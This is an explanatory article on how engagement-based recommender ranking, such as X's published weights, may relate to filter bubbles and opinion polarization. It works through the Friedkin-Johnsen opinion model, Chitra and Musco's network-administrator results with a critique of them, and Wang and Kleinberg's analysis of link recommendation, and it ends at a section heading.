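# Filter bubbles and polarization: how platforms' content curation can widen divides in social networks

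## What filter bubbles and polarization are

A filter bubble is a one-sided information diet that results from automatic content selection on a platform such as Facebook, YouTube or X. The activist Eli Pariser coined the term around 2010 and warned that a web personalized for each visitor would confine people to the opinions they already held. The idea caught on partly because it offered an answer to a puzzle described in *Understanding Filter Bubbles and Polarization in Social Networks* (Chitra and Musco, 2019): social networks expose people to more varied information than they would otherwise meet, yet researchers associate them with growing polarization over politics, science and health care. If a network's operator (the company that runs it and selects and orders its content) steers each user towards agreeable posts, divides could widen despite this variety. Chitra and Musco add that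 many researchers doubt the effect is large.

### How an operator builds a feed

The simplest feed is chronological. It lists posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first, and needs no prediction. Most large platforms now open on a feed that a recommender system assembles. *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) defines a recommender system as an algorithm that takes a large set of items and determines which of them to display to a user. On X this is the "For You" feed. It is the default, according to Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, and users who want to see only the accounts they follow have to switch manually.

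Platforms curate content in much the same steps, which the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025) outlines. The operator removes posts that break its rules, uses a method that needs little computation to pick promising candidates from what can be billions of items, and gives each candidate a score meant to capture the value of showing it to this user in this context. The details are easiest to see on X, because the company has published parts of its ranking code since 2023 and added the working weights in August 2026.

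Each time a user opens X's feed, the system gathers candidate posts. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) reports roughly 1,500 candidates in the 2023 version, about half of them from accounts the user followed. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) reports about 1,700 in the code X released in 2025. Good posts are harder to find among accounts the user doesn't follow. According to the notes to X's code (X, 2026), one neural network turns the user's history into a list of numbers, another does the same for every post, and the system fetches the posts whose numbers best match the user's. Filters then remove duplicates, posts the user has already seen, posts from blocked or muted accounts, and posts that are too old.

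A further model estimates, for every remaining post, the probability that the user will react to it in each of fifteen ways. These include likes, replies, reposts and time spent on the post, as well as negative reactions such as tapping "not interested", muting or blocking the author, and reporting. The model is adapted from Grok, the company's large language model, and bases its estimates on what the user has liked, answered and shared before. Meta is also merging language models with the recommenders behind Facebook, Instagram and Threads, according to a statement by Mark Zuckerberg that Bekavac and Mayer cite.

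The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

*score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ*

where *p* is the predicted probability of a reaction and *w* is what that reaction counts for. Engagement-based ranking means ordering posts in this way, by the predicted chance that a user will click, like, reply, share or keep watching. In the weights of August 2026, as Hutchinson (2026), in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*, reported, a like counts 0.5, a repost 1, following the author 4, a reply or a quote 5, and copying the post's link to share it 20. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, lists the negative weights as well: −43.2 for "not interested", −58.8 for muting the author, −234 for a report. Some readers of the code concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. That is a mistake, and X added a note to correct it. The weights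 multiply the probability that one viewer will act, never the tally of people who did, and a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like.

In a made-up example, post A comes from an account the user follows, and the model predicts a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply. Its score is 0.5 × 0.10 + 5 × 0.01 = 0.10. Post B comes from a stranger, and the model predicts a 4% chance of a like, a 4% chance of a reply and a 0.01% chance of a report. Its score is 0.02 + 0.20 − 0.023, or about 0.20. X multiplies the scores of posts from unfollowed accounts by 0.75, which lowers B's score to about 0.15, still higher than A's. The system also lowers the scores of an author's second and third posts so that no one account fills the screen, then puts the highest-scoring posts at the top.

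Li and Gao separate this sum into a forecast of how a user will react and the operator's judgement of how much that reaction is worth. X has revised its judgement more than once. A reply had a weight of 13.5 in 2023, and the weight of a like had risen to 0.708 by December 2026, according to Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a user's running commentary on the releases.

How a user responds to recommended posts affects what the platform recommends next. The Future of Free Speech's *Recommendation System Explainer* (2025) separates explicit signals, such as likes and search queries, from implicit ones, such as how long someone watches a video and what they ignore. Lingering over one party's posts can lead the model to predict that the user will linger over similar ones, so it shows more of them, giving the user more chances to do so. This loop also makes it hard to predict a post's reach from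 its score. Twitter (now X) once multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four, and Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* notes that the gain in reach could have been less than twofold or more than fourfold, depending on the user and the post.

The formula does not include political leaning. Bekavac and Mayer found a label for each post's leaning in the 2025 code, but a comment beside it marks it as being for metrics only, and no filter, ranking input or score adjustment in the release uses it. If a feed of this kind is one-sided, the most likely causes are therefore the pool of candidate posts and the predicted reactions. The predictions can favour either side, because people like posts they agree with but also reply to posts that infuriate them. In the August weights, a reply counts ten times as much as a like. Gregor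 Wiedemann, a computational social scientist at Leibniz-HBI, argues that a model trained on attention will learn to favour angry and insulting posts without anyone instructing it to. This is an expert's opinion about the code, not a measurement of what X's users see.

### From the Daily Me to the filter bubble

Concern about filter bubbles predates ranked feeds. In *Being Digital* (1995), Nicholas Negroponte, founder of the MIT Media Lab, described the "Daily Me", a virtual newspaper tailored to each reader's tastes. Students at the lab had already built an early version. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein used the phrase as a warning in *Republic.com* (2001), arguing that a democracy needs citizens who encounter things they did not choose and share some experiences with strangers. In Sunstein's view, readers who filter everything in advance lose both, and like-minded people who talk only among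 themselves adopt more extreme versions of their existing views.

Negroponte and Sunstein were mainly concerned with filters that readers set for themselves. Pariser's *The Filter Bubble* (2011) focused on filters set by companies, which work out who people are and what they like, show them content to match, and keep refining the match. An engineer had told Pariser that Google tailored search results using 57 pieces of data, including the user's location and type of computer. Pariser also asked friends to search for "Egypt" during the 2011 revolution. One friend's first page of results prominently featured links about the uprising, while another's had none.

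Pariser considered the filter dangerous because it is invisible. He argued that people who do not know a company has selected what they see can mistake it for an accurate picture of the world. They encounter less that conflicts with their views and become easier to manipulate, and public debate suffers. In Pariser's account, as Chitra and Musco restate it, companies filter this way because connecting users with what they already believe increases engagement and advertising revenue.

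Two friends' search results are an anecdote, and others who soon tried the same comparison got a different answer. In June 2011 the journalist Jacob Weisberg had five people of differing politics search for "John Boehner", "Obamacare" and similar terms, and found only minor differences, none of them apparently ideological. Both trials are too small to settle much, and both concern search engines, where the query already shows most of what the person wants. A social feed has no query, so the operator has to guess from past behaviour, and personalization can matter far more there than on Google.

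### Who does the selecting

An echo chamber is a group whose members mostly hear from people who agree with them, whatever the cause. A filter bubble is an echo chamber caused by the platform's automatic selection of content.

Suppose a woman follows forty left-wing accounts and reads their posts in chronological order. Nearly everything she sees is like-minded content (from sources on her political side), and she sees hardly any cross-cutting content (from sources on the other side). She may well be in an echo chamber, but one created by her choice of accounts rather than by a ranking system. Now suppose a man follows twenty accounts on each side but sees posts from only one side, because the platform's ranking system predicts that he will skip the rest. His feed is a filter bubble, even if he regularly hears opposing views from his family.

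In practice, users and platform operators both shape what a feed shows. Users decide whom to follow, which groups to join and what to click, while the operator decides which followed accounts come first and which strangers to add. Because the operator's system works from a record of the user's own choices, a one-sided ranked feed may only reproduce the user's one-sided taste. Measuring how much users narrow their own feeds therefore requires comparing real feeds with what the same users would have seen without the ranking. Researchers usually use a chronological feed for this comparison, but it is imperfect because operators also suggest accounts to follow, and those suggestions may already have influenced whom the user follows.

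### Three meanings of polarization

"Polarization" is an even looser word. Opinion polarization is how far apart people's opinions on an issue are; Chitra and Musco measure it as the sum of squared distances from the mean opinion. Affective polarization is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other one. A third usage refers to how far audiences on opposite sides get their information from different sources.

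An example with four imaginary people shows how these differ. Two belong to one party and two to another, and their opinions on a tax, on a scale from −1 to 1, are −0.4, −0.2, 0.2 and 0.4. On a scale of warmth from 0 to 100, each rates their own party 70 and the other party 40. Each gets half their news from their own side's sources. In the table, one thing changes at a time.

| What changes | Opinions | Opinion polarization | Warmth gap | News from own side |
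|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the start) | −0.4, −0.2, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.40 | 30 | 50% |
| Every opinion doubles in strength | −0.8, −0.4, 0.4, 0.8 | 1.60 | 30 | 50% |
| Ratings of the other party fall to 10 | −0.4, −0.2, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.40 | 60 | 50% |
| Everyone drops the other side's sources | −0.4, −0.2, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.40 | 30 | 100% |
| Everyone moves 0.3 to the right | −0.1, 0.1, 0.5, 0.7 | 0.40 | 30 | 50% |

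The last row shows a political shift without any kind of polarization. Three of the four people now lean right, whereas two leaned each way at the start, but nobody has moved away from anybody else. A shift like that could decide a referendum, and an operator able to cause it would hold a good deal of power. Evidence that a feed pushes all its users in one political direction is evidence of influence, and it is relevant to polarization only if the feed pushes one camp harder than the other.

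The three may well occur together. People who stop hearing from the other side may come to dislike it, and people who dislike it may stop listening. But this has to be tested, and a study that measures one of the three cannot replace studies of the others.

### The claim in four links

The claim that operators' feeds divide society combines four claims: the operator's aim shapes the ranking, the ranking shapes what users see, what users see shapes what they think and feel, and these individual changes add up across the network. Any one of these can be false even if the others are true.

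A platform that weights its ranking formula toward engagement, as X does, may change the mix of posts very little for a user who already follows only one side. A user whose feed does become more one-sided may keep the same opinions, because they rest on upbringing, work, religion and many other sources outside the feed. When individuals do change their opinions, their friends may persuade them to change back, or may adopt the new opinions and spread them.

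The chain can also work in more than one way. In Pariser's version, ranking shows users too much that they agree with. In a rival version, it shows them the most maddening posts from the other side, and they come to despise opponents they see all the time. Both versions start with engagement-based ranking, but they predict opposite effects on exposure to opposing views. Showing users more cross-cutting content as a remedy for the first problem could therefore make the second worse.

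Company documents and released code offer evidence about how the operator's goal affects the ranking. Feed audits compare what an algorithm shows with a baseline, such as a chronological feed, to test whether the ranking changes what users see. Field experiments alter real users' feeds and then survey those users to test whether what they see changes their opinions and feelings. Researchers use mathematical models and population trends to study how these individual changes add up.

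These methods have different limits. Bekavac and Mayer observe that audits of output can show how a system behaves but not why. Code shows which mechanisms exist, but without the operator's settings, researchers can't tell how strongly they act. An experiment on scattered individuals doesn't change their friends' feeds, so it will miss any effect that appears only when a whole network changes at once.

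## A model of a platform that filters what users see

A mathematical model lets researchers change a whole network at once. Chitra and Musco built one to test whether Pariser's theory is consistent when written as equations. They assume that a platform's operator benefits when users see posts they agree with, that its feed can change who hears from whom, and that people's opinions move towards the opinions they hear. They then calculate how these effects combine when everyone in a network influences everyone else. They released a preprint in June 2019, presented a shorter version at a workshop that August, and published it at the data-mining conference WSDM under a new title, *Analyzing the Impact of Filter Bubbles on Social Network Polarization* (2020).

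### How opinions settle

Chitra and Musco start from the Friedkin-Johnsen model, which Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990. It represents a social network as people joined by links. The weight of a link, *wᵢⱼ*, represents how much people *i* and *j* interact, and is the same in both directions. Chitra and Musco suggest that on a platform, this weight is how often one person sees the other in the news feed. Each person's opinion is a number from −1 to 1, where −1 and 1 are the most extreme positions and 0 is neutral. The number can represent a view on a narrow issue, such as a tax loophole, or a broad liberal or conservative leaning.

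Everyone in the model has two opinions. The innate opinion, *sᵢ*, is what a person would think with no influence from others. It reflects background, religion, where the person lives and so on, and it never changes. The expressed opinion, *zᵢ*, is what other people hear, and it changes step by step according to this rule:

*new zᵢ = (sᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼzⱼ) / (1 + dᵢ)*

Here *dᵢ* is the total weight of the person's links. The rule is a weighted average of the person's innate opinion, which has weight 1, and the neighbours' expressed opinions, each weighted by the link to that neighbour. For example, if a woman's innate opinion is 1 and her two neighbours, each linked to her with weight 1, express 0 and −0.4, she will express (1 + 0 − 0.4) / 3 = 0.2. An older model by Morris DeGroot leaves out the innate opinion, so everyone in a connected network ends up with the same view, whereas Friedkin and Johnsen's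 model lets differences last.

The same rule describes people who try to avoid discomfort. As Miyauchi, Kuroki and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Algorithmic Interventions in Opinion Dynamics*, recount, Bindel and colleagues recast the model as a game. Each player pays a cost for voicing something other than the innate opinion, and a further cost for differing from neighbours:

*cost to i = (zᵢ − sᵢ)² + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ(zᵢ − zⱼ)²*

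The weighted average is exactly the opinion that keeps this cost lowest while everyone else stays put.

As people repeat the step, the changes shrink and the opinions come to rest. At that point each person's expressed opinion already equals the average that the rule prescribes. Writing this condition for everybody at once gives *(L + I)z = s*, or

*z = (L + I)⁻¹s*

where *z* and *s* are the lists of all expressed and all innate opinions. *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves a list unchanged when it multiplies it. *L*, the graph Laplacian, is a table of the network with one row and one column per person. Each person's total link weight *dᵢ* stands on the diagonal, and −*wᵢⱼ* stands where the row of *i* meets the column of *j*. Multiplying *L* by the opinions gives, for each person, Σⱼ *wᵢⱼ*(*zᵢ* − *zⱼ*), the weighted gap between that person and their neighbours. The equation therefore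 splits an innate opinion into the part a person expresses and the part that social pressure holds back. It always has exactly one solution.

Each link has the same weight in both directions, so the mean expressed opinion equals the mean innate opinion, whatever the weights. Reweighting links can therefore move people's opinions closer together or further apart, but it cannot shift the network's average opinion towards either side.

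### Polarization, disagreement and internal conflict

Three sums describe how divided a network is:

*P = Σᵢ (zᵢ − mean)²*

*D = Σ wᵢⱼ(zᵢ − zⱼ)², counting each link once*

*C = Σᵢ (zᵢ − sᵢ)²*

*P* is opinion polarization. In a network of *n* people, it runs from 0, when everyone agrees, to *n*, when half express 1 and half express −1. *D* is disagreement, the squared difference between connected people's opinions, weighted by how much they interact. *C* is internal conflict, the distance between what people think and what they express.

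Polarization measures how spread out opinions are across the whole network, while disagreement measures only the differences between people who are in contact. Two hostile camps that never meet therefore have high polarization and no disagreement. Musco, Musco and Tsourakakis (2017), in *Minimizing Polarization and Disagreement in Social Networks*, illustrate the difference with three people whose opinions lie on a scale from 0 to 1. Two have the innate opinion 0 and one has the innate opinion 1, and a platform may recommend a single link of weight 1. If it links the two who agree, nobody's opinion changes, so disagreement is 0 and polarization is 0.67. If it links one of them to the dissenter, their opinions move to 1/3 and 2/3, which lowers polarization to 0.22 but raises disagreement to 0.11. A platform that minimizes only disagreement will therefore recommend the first link, even though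 it leaves polarization higher.

Once opinions have settled, the three sums obey a conservation law:

*P + 2D + C = Σᵢ (sᵢ − mean)²*

The proof starts from the resting state, where *s = z + Lz*. Subtracting the mean from *s* and *z*, then summing the squares on each side, gives three terms on the right. The square of *z* gives *P*. The cross term, 2*zᵀLz*, is twice the disagreement. The square of *Lz* is the internal conflict, because *Lz* is the gap between innate and expressed opinions. The three terms add up to the sum of squares of the mean-centered innate opinions, so reweighting links cannot change the total.

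None of the terms can be negative, so expressed opinions can never be more polarized than innate ones. Biondi, Boldrini and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics of opinion polarization*, consider this a serious limitation of the simplified Friedkin-Johnsen model that most computer scientists use, including Chitra and Musco. In this model, filtering can cut people off from contacts who moderate them, returning them to the opinions they would hold alone, but it cannot push them any further. The model therefore doesn't capture Sunstein's fear that like-minded people talk one another into more extreme views.

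The conservation law also implies that the more polarized a settled network is, the less discomfort its members feel in total. Their costs in Bindel and colleagues' game add up to 2*D* + *C*, because the people at both ends of a link feel its disagreement. The law makes this total equal to a constant minus *P*.

### The network administrator

Chitra and Musco add a network administrator to this model, who represents the platform's operator. First, the users' opinions settle, given the current links. Then the administrator treats those opinions as fixed and chooses new link weights that make disagreement as small as possible, and the two steps repeat.

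Disagreement serves here as a "proxy" for engagement, on the assumption that people engage more with content they agree with. Real operators may not want less disagreement, since posts that infuriate people can also provoke replies.

Without restrictions, the administrator would delete every link, since people who never interact never disagree. Chitra and Musco therefore hold each person's total weight *dᵢ* constant. The administrator can change whom a user hears from but not how much time the user spends on the platform. They also set a budget, ε, for how far the new weights may depart from the original ones, *w⁰ᵢⱼ*:

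*√Σ(wᵢⱼ − w⁰ᵢⱼ)² < ε √Σ(w⁰ᵢⱼ)²*

Each side is a Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The comparison is always with the original network, so small changes over many rounds cannot add up to more than the budget.

The share of edge weight that the administrator can move under a given ε depends on where the weight goes. Changes are squared, so a concentrated change counts for more than the same total spread over many links. This means ε = 0.5 isn't equivalent to "half the links", although Chitra and Musco's introduction could be read that way because it refers to changing 40% of the edge weight. Suppose every user has 100 links of weight 1. With ε = 0.5, the administrator could delete 20 of each user's links and spread the freed weight evenly over the other 80, which reaches the limit exactly. If all the freed weight went to one link instead, the administrator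 could delete only four of each user's links.

### An example with four people

Imagine two people with innate opinion 1 and two with innate opinion −1. Each has a link of weight 2 to the other member of their own camp and a link of weight 1 to each member of the other camp. Call a person's total weight across camps *B*, so *B* = 2 at the start. By symmetry the members of each camp express the same opinion, and solving the equation gives

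*z = ±1 / (1 + 2B)*

With *B* = 2, everyone expresses an opinion of 0.2 or −0.2. Polarization is 4 × 0.2² = 0.16. The four links between the camps have a total weight of 4, and each joins people whose opinions differ by 0.4, so disagreement is 4 × 0.4² = 0.64.

The administrator now has a budget of ε = 0.5. With opinions fixed, only links between camps produce disagreement, so the administrator shifts as much weight from these links to links within camps as the budget allows. This amounts to one unit per person, a quarter of each person's total, and lowers *B* from 2 to 1. Disagreement immediately halves, from 0.64 to 0.32.

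The users then respond to hearing more from their own side. The other side moderates them less, so their opinions move out to 0.33 and −0.33. Polarization rises to 0.44, nearly three times its starting value. Disagreement rises to 0.89, which is higher than before the administrator intervened. Only half as much weight connects the two camps, but their opinions are further apart, and disagreement depends on the square of that distance.

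The table gives settled values for several choices of *B*, with the budget each one requires.

| Weight across camps, per person | ε used | Expressed opinions | Polarization | Disagreement | Internal conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | ±0.14 | 0.08 | 0.49 | 2.94 |
| 2 (the start) | 0 | ±0.20 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 2.56 |
| 1 | 0.5 | ±0.33 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 1.78 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | ±0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
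| 0.125 | 0.94 | ±0.80 | 2.56 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 0 | 1 | ±1.00 | 4.00 | 0 | 0 |

In every row, polarization, twice the disagreement, and internal conflict add up to 4, as the conservation law requires. As the administrator separates the camps, polarization keeps rising, while disagreement rises and then falls. Disagreement ends up lower than it started only if the administrator's budget exceeds about 0.94, which is enough to cut nearly all contact between the camps.

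The top row shows that both disagreement and polarization would have fallen if the administrator had spent the same budget in the opposite direction, moving a unit of weight from inside the camps to across them. It never does this because it treats opinions as fixed, and disagreement would jump to 0.96 before users had time to adjust. The harm in the model therefore comes from an administrator that responds to what users think today and ignores how its own changes will affect them. *Towards Consensus* (2022), a later study of the same kind of network, reports that connecting people who disagree is an effective way to reduce polarization, and contrasts this with Chitra and Musco's result.

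Chitra and Musco give a different intuition for why polarization should rise. Users settle on the opinions that minimize *D* + *C*. Combined with the conservation law, they argue, this means that users maximize *P* + *D*, so an administrator who reduces *D* should increase *P*. This heuristic is useful but is not a proof, because the law holds only for settled opinions and so can't be used to compare them with unsettled ones. In the example, *P* + *D* is 0.80 at the start, but it would be 20 if all four people voiced their innate opinions. A fall in disagreement also need not raise polarization, since internal conflict can rise instead, as it does in the top row.

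The argument that the alternation settles is sound. The users minimize *D* + *C*. The administrator minimizes *D* by changing the links, which do not affect *C*, so its move also lowers *D* + *C*. In the example, the sum goes from 3.20 to 2.88 when the administrator moves, and to 2.67 when the users settle. Because the sum never rises and cannot fall below zero, it must level off. Each side also faces a convex problem, in which any local minimum is a global minimum. Standard results then guarantee that the process approaches a point where neither side can improve by a small change, though a better arrangement may still exist. Chitra and Musco found that alternating reached better solutions than the general-purpose optimization methods they tried.

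### Tests on Twitter and Reddit

Chitra and Musco ran the process on two small networks that other researchers had collected and Musco and colleagues had already used. The Twitter network has 548 users and 3,638 links, representing interactions during a debate about the 2013 election for Delhi's legislative assembly. The Reddit network has 556 people who posted in the site's politics forum and 8,969 links. Two people are linked if they both posted in at least two other forums during the same period. The Reddit links therefore reflect shared interests, and nobody knows how many of these people read one another's posts.

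At ε = 0.5, polarization rose by a factor of about 60 on Twitter and about 700 on Reddit. Chitra and Musco give these figures in both the preprint and the workshop version. They also mention a rise of more than 40-fold for a 40% change in their introduction, and highlight 30-fold and 200-fold rises in their slides. These lower numbers appear to come from earlier points on the same curves.

The administrator was trying to reduce disagreement, but the results differed between the two networks. The review *Evaluation and Control of Opinion Polarization and Disagreement* (2021) summarizes the tests as showing that disagreement shrinks as ε grows, which fits Twitter. On Reddit, however, disagreement was higher than at the start for every ε below 0.7, so the administrator failed to reduce it without a very large budget. Chitra and Musco call this surprising. The four-person example suggests an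 explanation, because disagreement there also rises until the administrator has cut most of the contact between camps.

### Why the increases are so large

Polarization among the Reddit users could grow 700-fold because it started very low. Among 556 people it cannot exceed 556, so it must have started below 0.8. The users' expressed opinions therefore typically began less than 0.04 from the mean, on a scale from −1 to 1. The same calculation for Twitter gives less than 0.13. Both networks started close to unanimous, and a large increase from such a small starting value reveals little about how far apart people end up. If the Reddit users began 0.01 from the mean, for example, a 700-fold rise would leave them about 0.26 from it. Musco and colleagues found equally extreme ratios in the other direction, reporting that a redesigned Reddit network could reduce the sum of polarization and disagreement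 about 60,000-fold.

The way Chitra and Musco inferred innate opinions probably contributes as well. They had no survey of what these users thought. A program scored the sentiment of each user's posts, and they averaged the scores and took the result as the user's settled expressed opinion. They then ran the equation backwards, *s = (L + I)z*, and cut any result beyond −1 or 1 back to that limit. For one person the calculation is

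*sᵢ = zᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ(zᵢ − zⱼ)*

and it magnifies small differences. The average Reddit user in the data has 32 links. If each link weighs 1, and such a user scores 0.10 while the neighbours average 0.07, the formula gives 0.10 + 32 × 0.03 = 1.06, which the cut reduces to 1. A gap of 0.03 could easily be noise in the sentiment scores. The calculation turns it into an extremist whom 32 acquaintances are holding back. A network full of such people has a great deal of hidden polarization for an administrator to release.

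Chitra and Musco call the inferred opinions a rough estimate, and better ones are hard to get. Miyauchi and colleagues note that finding out what users believe on a single topic takes either a large survey or extensive analysis of their behaviour. They describe how Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by giving each user an innate opinion of −1 or 1 at random and calculating the average result, or by searching for the worst possible combination of opinions. Chitra and Musco's tests on Twitter and Reddit use only the one inferred set, so it is unclear how much the figures of 60 and 700 depend on it.

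The rule for averaging is a further cause. A person's innate opinion always has a weight of 1, however many links they have, so Miyauchi and colleagues describe susceptibility in this version of the model as *d* / (1 + *d*), where *d* is the total weight of the person's links. Someone with 32 links of weight 1 takes 97% of their expressed opinion from other people and 3% from their innate opinion. Biondi and colleagues object that this leaves no way to set a person's stubbornness separately from their amount of contact with others. They also point out that researchers have validated the Friedkin-Johnsen model on small and medium-sized groups, which are far smaller than a platform with millions of users.

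This choice has a large effect on the ratios. Suppose everyone in a network has the same total weight *d*. Reweighting the links can then multiply polarization by at most (1 + 2*d*)², which happens when all links cross between two opposed camps at the start and none do at the end. This maximum is above 4,000 with the average Reddit user's 32 links and a little over 700 with the average Twitter user's 13. Chitra and Musco observe that the Twitter network was more resilient, which may be partly because its users have fewer links. Cinus and colleagues, in a model that Miyauchi and colleagues also cover, instead give each user a fixed attention budget, so that the weights on the accounts a user follows add up to 1. A user's innate opinion then counts for half. Under that rule, no administrator could raise polarization more than ninefold in a network of two-way links.

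Chitra and Musco's demonstration on an artificial network gives a better sense of scale. Polarization rose by 180% when the administrator changed 20% of the edge weight, and by 260% when it changed 30%. That is roughly a tripling, close to the four-person result. Within the model, the finding that this kind of administrator increases polarization depends less on the details than the size of the increase does.

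### Fragile consensus

Chitra and Musco also used the stochastic block model, a standard method for generating random networks, to test whether such sensitivity is specific to the two datasets. The model divides 2*n* people into two camps of *n*. Any two people in the same camp are linked with probability *p*, and any two in different camps with a smaller probability *q*. Everyone in one camp has the innate opinion 1, and everyone in the other has −1.

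Each person then has *nq* links to the other camp on average, and polarization comes out at about

*P ≈ 2n / (2nq + 1)²*

The expression above follows from the four-person formula with *B* = *nq*. Every opinion settles at ±1/(1 + 2*B*), and the expression is the sum of the squares over 2*n* people. It is exact for a network in which every link has its average weight. It is harder to show that random networks behave like this average one. Chitra and Musco prove that polarization stays within constant factors of the formula with a probability of at least 97% if the network is large enough, the camps are moderately dense, and people have on average at least one link to the other camp.

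Polarization falls steeply as people gain links to the other camp. Even when everybody's innate opinion is as extreme as the scale allows, polarization is only 1/121 of its maximum with five such links per person, and 1/9 with one. Cutting the links from five to one therefore raises polarization about 13-fold. Chitra and Musco call the five-link state a fragile consensus, because people appear to agree but their agreement depends on a few contacts that an operator could remove. If each person also has 95 links inside their own camp, the four removed links are only 4% of the total, and a user might not notice the change.

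The danger depends on there being few links between the camps. Chitra and Musco write that polarization can be significantly higher even when *q* barely changes, but the formula gives that claim little support. Removing a tenth of the links between camps raises polarization by at most 23%, and halving them raises it less than fourfold. Someone with 50 friends in each camp would have to lose a large part of their feed before polarization rose dramatically.

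The density of links inside the camps, *p*, does not appear in the formula, which Chitra and Musco find highly counterintuitive. People in the same camp already express the same opinion, so a link between them changes neither person's opinion. Five friends on the other side moderate a person's opinion equally whether that person has ten like-minded contacts or a thousand. This is also because the model sets no limit on users' attention. If users could take in only a fixed number of posts, additional like-minded contacts would crowd out the other side, and *p* would matter. An operator could then raise polarization just by recommending more friends from the user's own side, without removing any links across camps.

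### A penalty on concentrated changes

Chitra and Musco propose a remedy that requires no knowledge of anyone's politics. They change what the administrator minimizes from *D* to

*D + γ Σ wᵢⱼ²*

where γ is a constant that sets the strength of the penalty. This technique, regularization, is common in statistics and machine learning. Because each person's total weight is fixed, the sum of squares is smallest when the weight is spread evenly. Ten units spread over ten friends contribute 10 to the sum, while ten units on one friend contribute 100. An administrator who faces this penalty has a reason to make slight changes to many links and to avoid building a user's feed around a few agreeable people. Chitra and Musco compare the effect to a news feed that sometimes shows a random story from a random friend.

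With γ = 0.2, polarization rose by at most 4% on either network, whatever the value of ε, and disagreement rose by at most 5%. Chitra and Musco conclude that an operator could avoid polarizing its users with almost no harm to its own objective.

The choice of baseline weakens this conclusion. Both percentages compare the result with the untouched network, but the relevant comparison for an operator is with what it would gain from filtering without the penalty. On Twitter, the unpenalized administrator reduced disagreement, and the scale of the plot extends to a fall of about 60%. An operator that gave up this reduction would lose much more than 5%.

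The penalty may also be so strong that it leaves the administrator little room to personalize what users see. On Reddit, the average squared gap between two users' starting opinions was below 0.003. Adding weight to a link between two such users raises disagreement at about that rate, but if the link already weighs 1, it raises the penalty at a rate of at least 0.4, more than a hundred times as fast. Such an administrator will mostly keep weights even and pay little attention to who agrees with whom, which would explain why a larger budget made no difference. A milder penalty that allowed more personalization would be a more informative test, but Chitra and Musco report results for only one value of γ.

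Other work also supports the idea that an operator need not choose between its own goal and a less divided network. Wang and Kleinberg later showed that recommending relevant content is not inherently incompatible with reducing polarization and disagreement. Chitra and Musco's Reddit results point the same way. Filtering without the penalty increased disagreement at every budget below 0.7, on a plot whose scale extends to a 400% increase. Over much of that range, an administrator trying to reduce disagreement would probably have ended up with less of it under the penalty.

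## Models that reach other conclusions

Chitra and Musco's administrator redistributes a fixed amount of contact, but operators can also add contact, for example through "people you may know" suggestions. In *On the Relationship Between Relevance and Conflict in Online Social Link Recommendations*, Wang and Kleinberg (2023) studied such suggestions in the same Friedkin-Johnsen model and proved that a new link never increases the sum of polarization and disagreement, whichever users it connects.

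### Adding links and replacing them

Suppose an operator adds a link of weight 1 between two people, *i* and *j*. Once everyone's opinions have settled again, the sum has changed by

*change in P + D = −(zᵢ − zⱼ)² / (1 + rᵢⱼ)*

Here *zᵢ* and *zⱼ* are the opinions the two people expressed before the link existed, and *rᵢⱼ* is a kind of distance between them in the network. It equals the gap that would remain between their expressed opinions if *i* had the innate opinion 1, *j* had −1 and everyone else had 0, so it shrinks as more short paths join them. The change is minus a square divided by a positive number, so it is never positive. In the earlier network of two camps with two people each, members of opposite camps express 0.2 and −0.2, and *r* between them is 0.34. Adding another link between the camps lowers the sum from 0.80 to 0.68. Adding one within a camp leaves it at 0.80, because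 the two people it joins already express the same opinion.

Wang and Kleinberg then asked how much of this benefit ordinary recommenders deliver. They hid 100 real links from each of the Twitter and Reddit networks that Chitra and Musco had used and mixed them with 100 to 1,000 pairs of people who had no link. Each of 13 methods then distributed a total weight of 100 among these candidates. Only the weight on real links counted, as a stand-in for suggestions that users accept. The score was the fall in *P + D* as a share of the largest fall possible with that weight. On Reddit, a neural network trained on the pattern of links scored as high as 0.95, while the Jaccard index, which favours pairs with a large share of friends in common, mostly scored below 0.2. One of the 13 methods ignored relevance and minimized *P + D*. It found the fewest real links but usually reduced *P + D* the most.

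Wang and Kleinberg conclude that links recommended for engagement may provoke less conflict than people have thought. The test offers limited support for this, because the theorem rules out in advance any recommendation that increases conflict, so the 13 methods could differ only in how much they reduced it.

The same algebra explains why filtering has the opposite effect. In *Local Edge Dynamics and Opinion Polarization*, Bhalla, Lechowicz and Musco (2023) show that deleting a link raises the sum by (*zᵢ* − *zⱼ*)² / (1 − *rᵢⱼ*). Chitra and Musco's administrator has to take weight from one link to give it to another. Bhalla and colleagues prove that such a swap increases the sum whenever the opinion gap across the deleted link is more than about 1.3 times the gap across the new one. In this model, contact between like-minded people raises the sum only when it replaces contact with the other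 side.

Real platforms probably fall between the two cases. A new friend adds a link, but a user with twenty minutes to spend will then see fewer posts from existing friends. Wang and Kleinberg let total contact grow, which in this model also makes people more conformist. They point out that, under the conservation law, every link that lowers *P + D* raises unhappiness, measured as disagreement plus internal conflict, by the same amount.

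The theorem also covers only the sum of polarization and disagreement, and polarization alone can rise when an operator adds a link. For example, suppose two moderates who don't know each other have innate opinions of 0.6 and −0.6. The first has a single friend whose innate opinion is −1, and the second has a single friend at 1. With links of weight 1, the moderates express 0.07 and −0.07, and their friends express −0.47 and 0.47. If the operator links the moderates, their expressed opinions move to 0.03 and −0.03. They then pull their friends slightly less toward the center, and the friends move out to −0.49 and 0.49. Disagreement falls from 0.57 to 0.53, but polarization rises from 0.44 to 0.47.

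### When users also drop links

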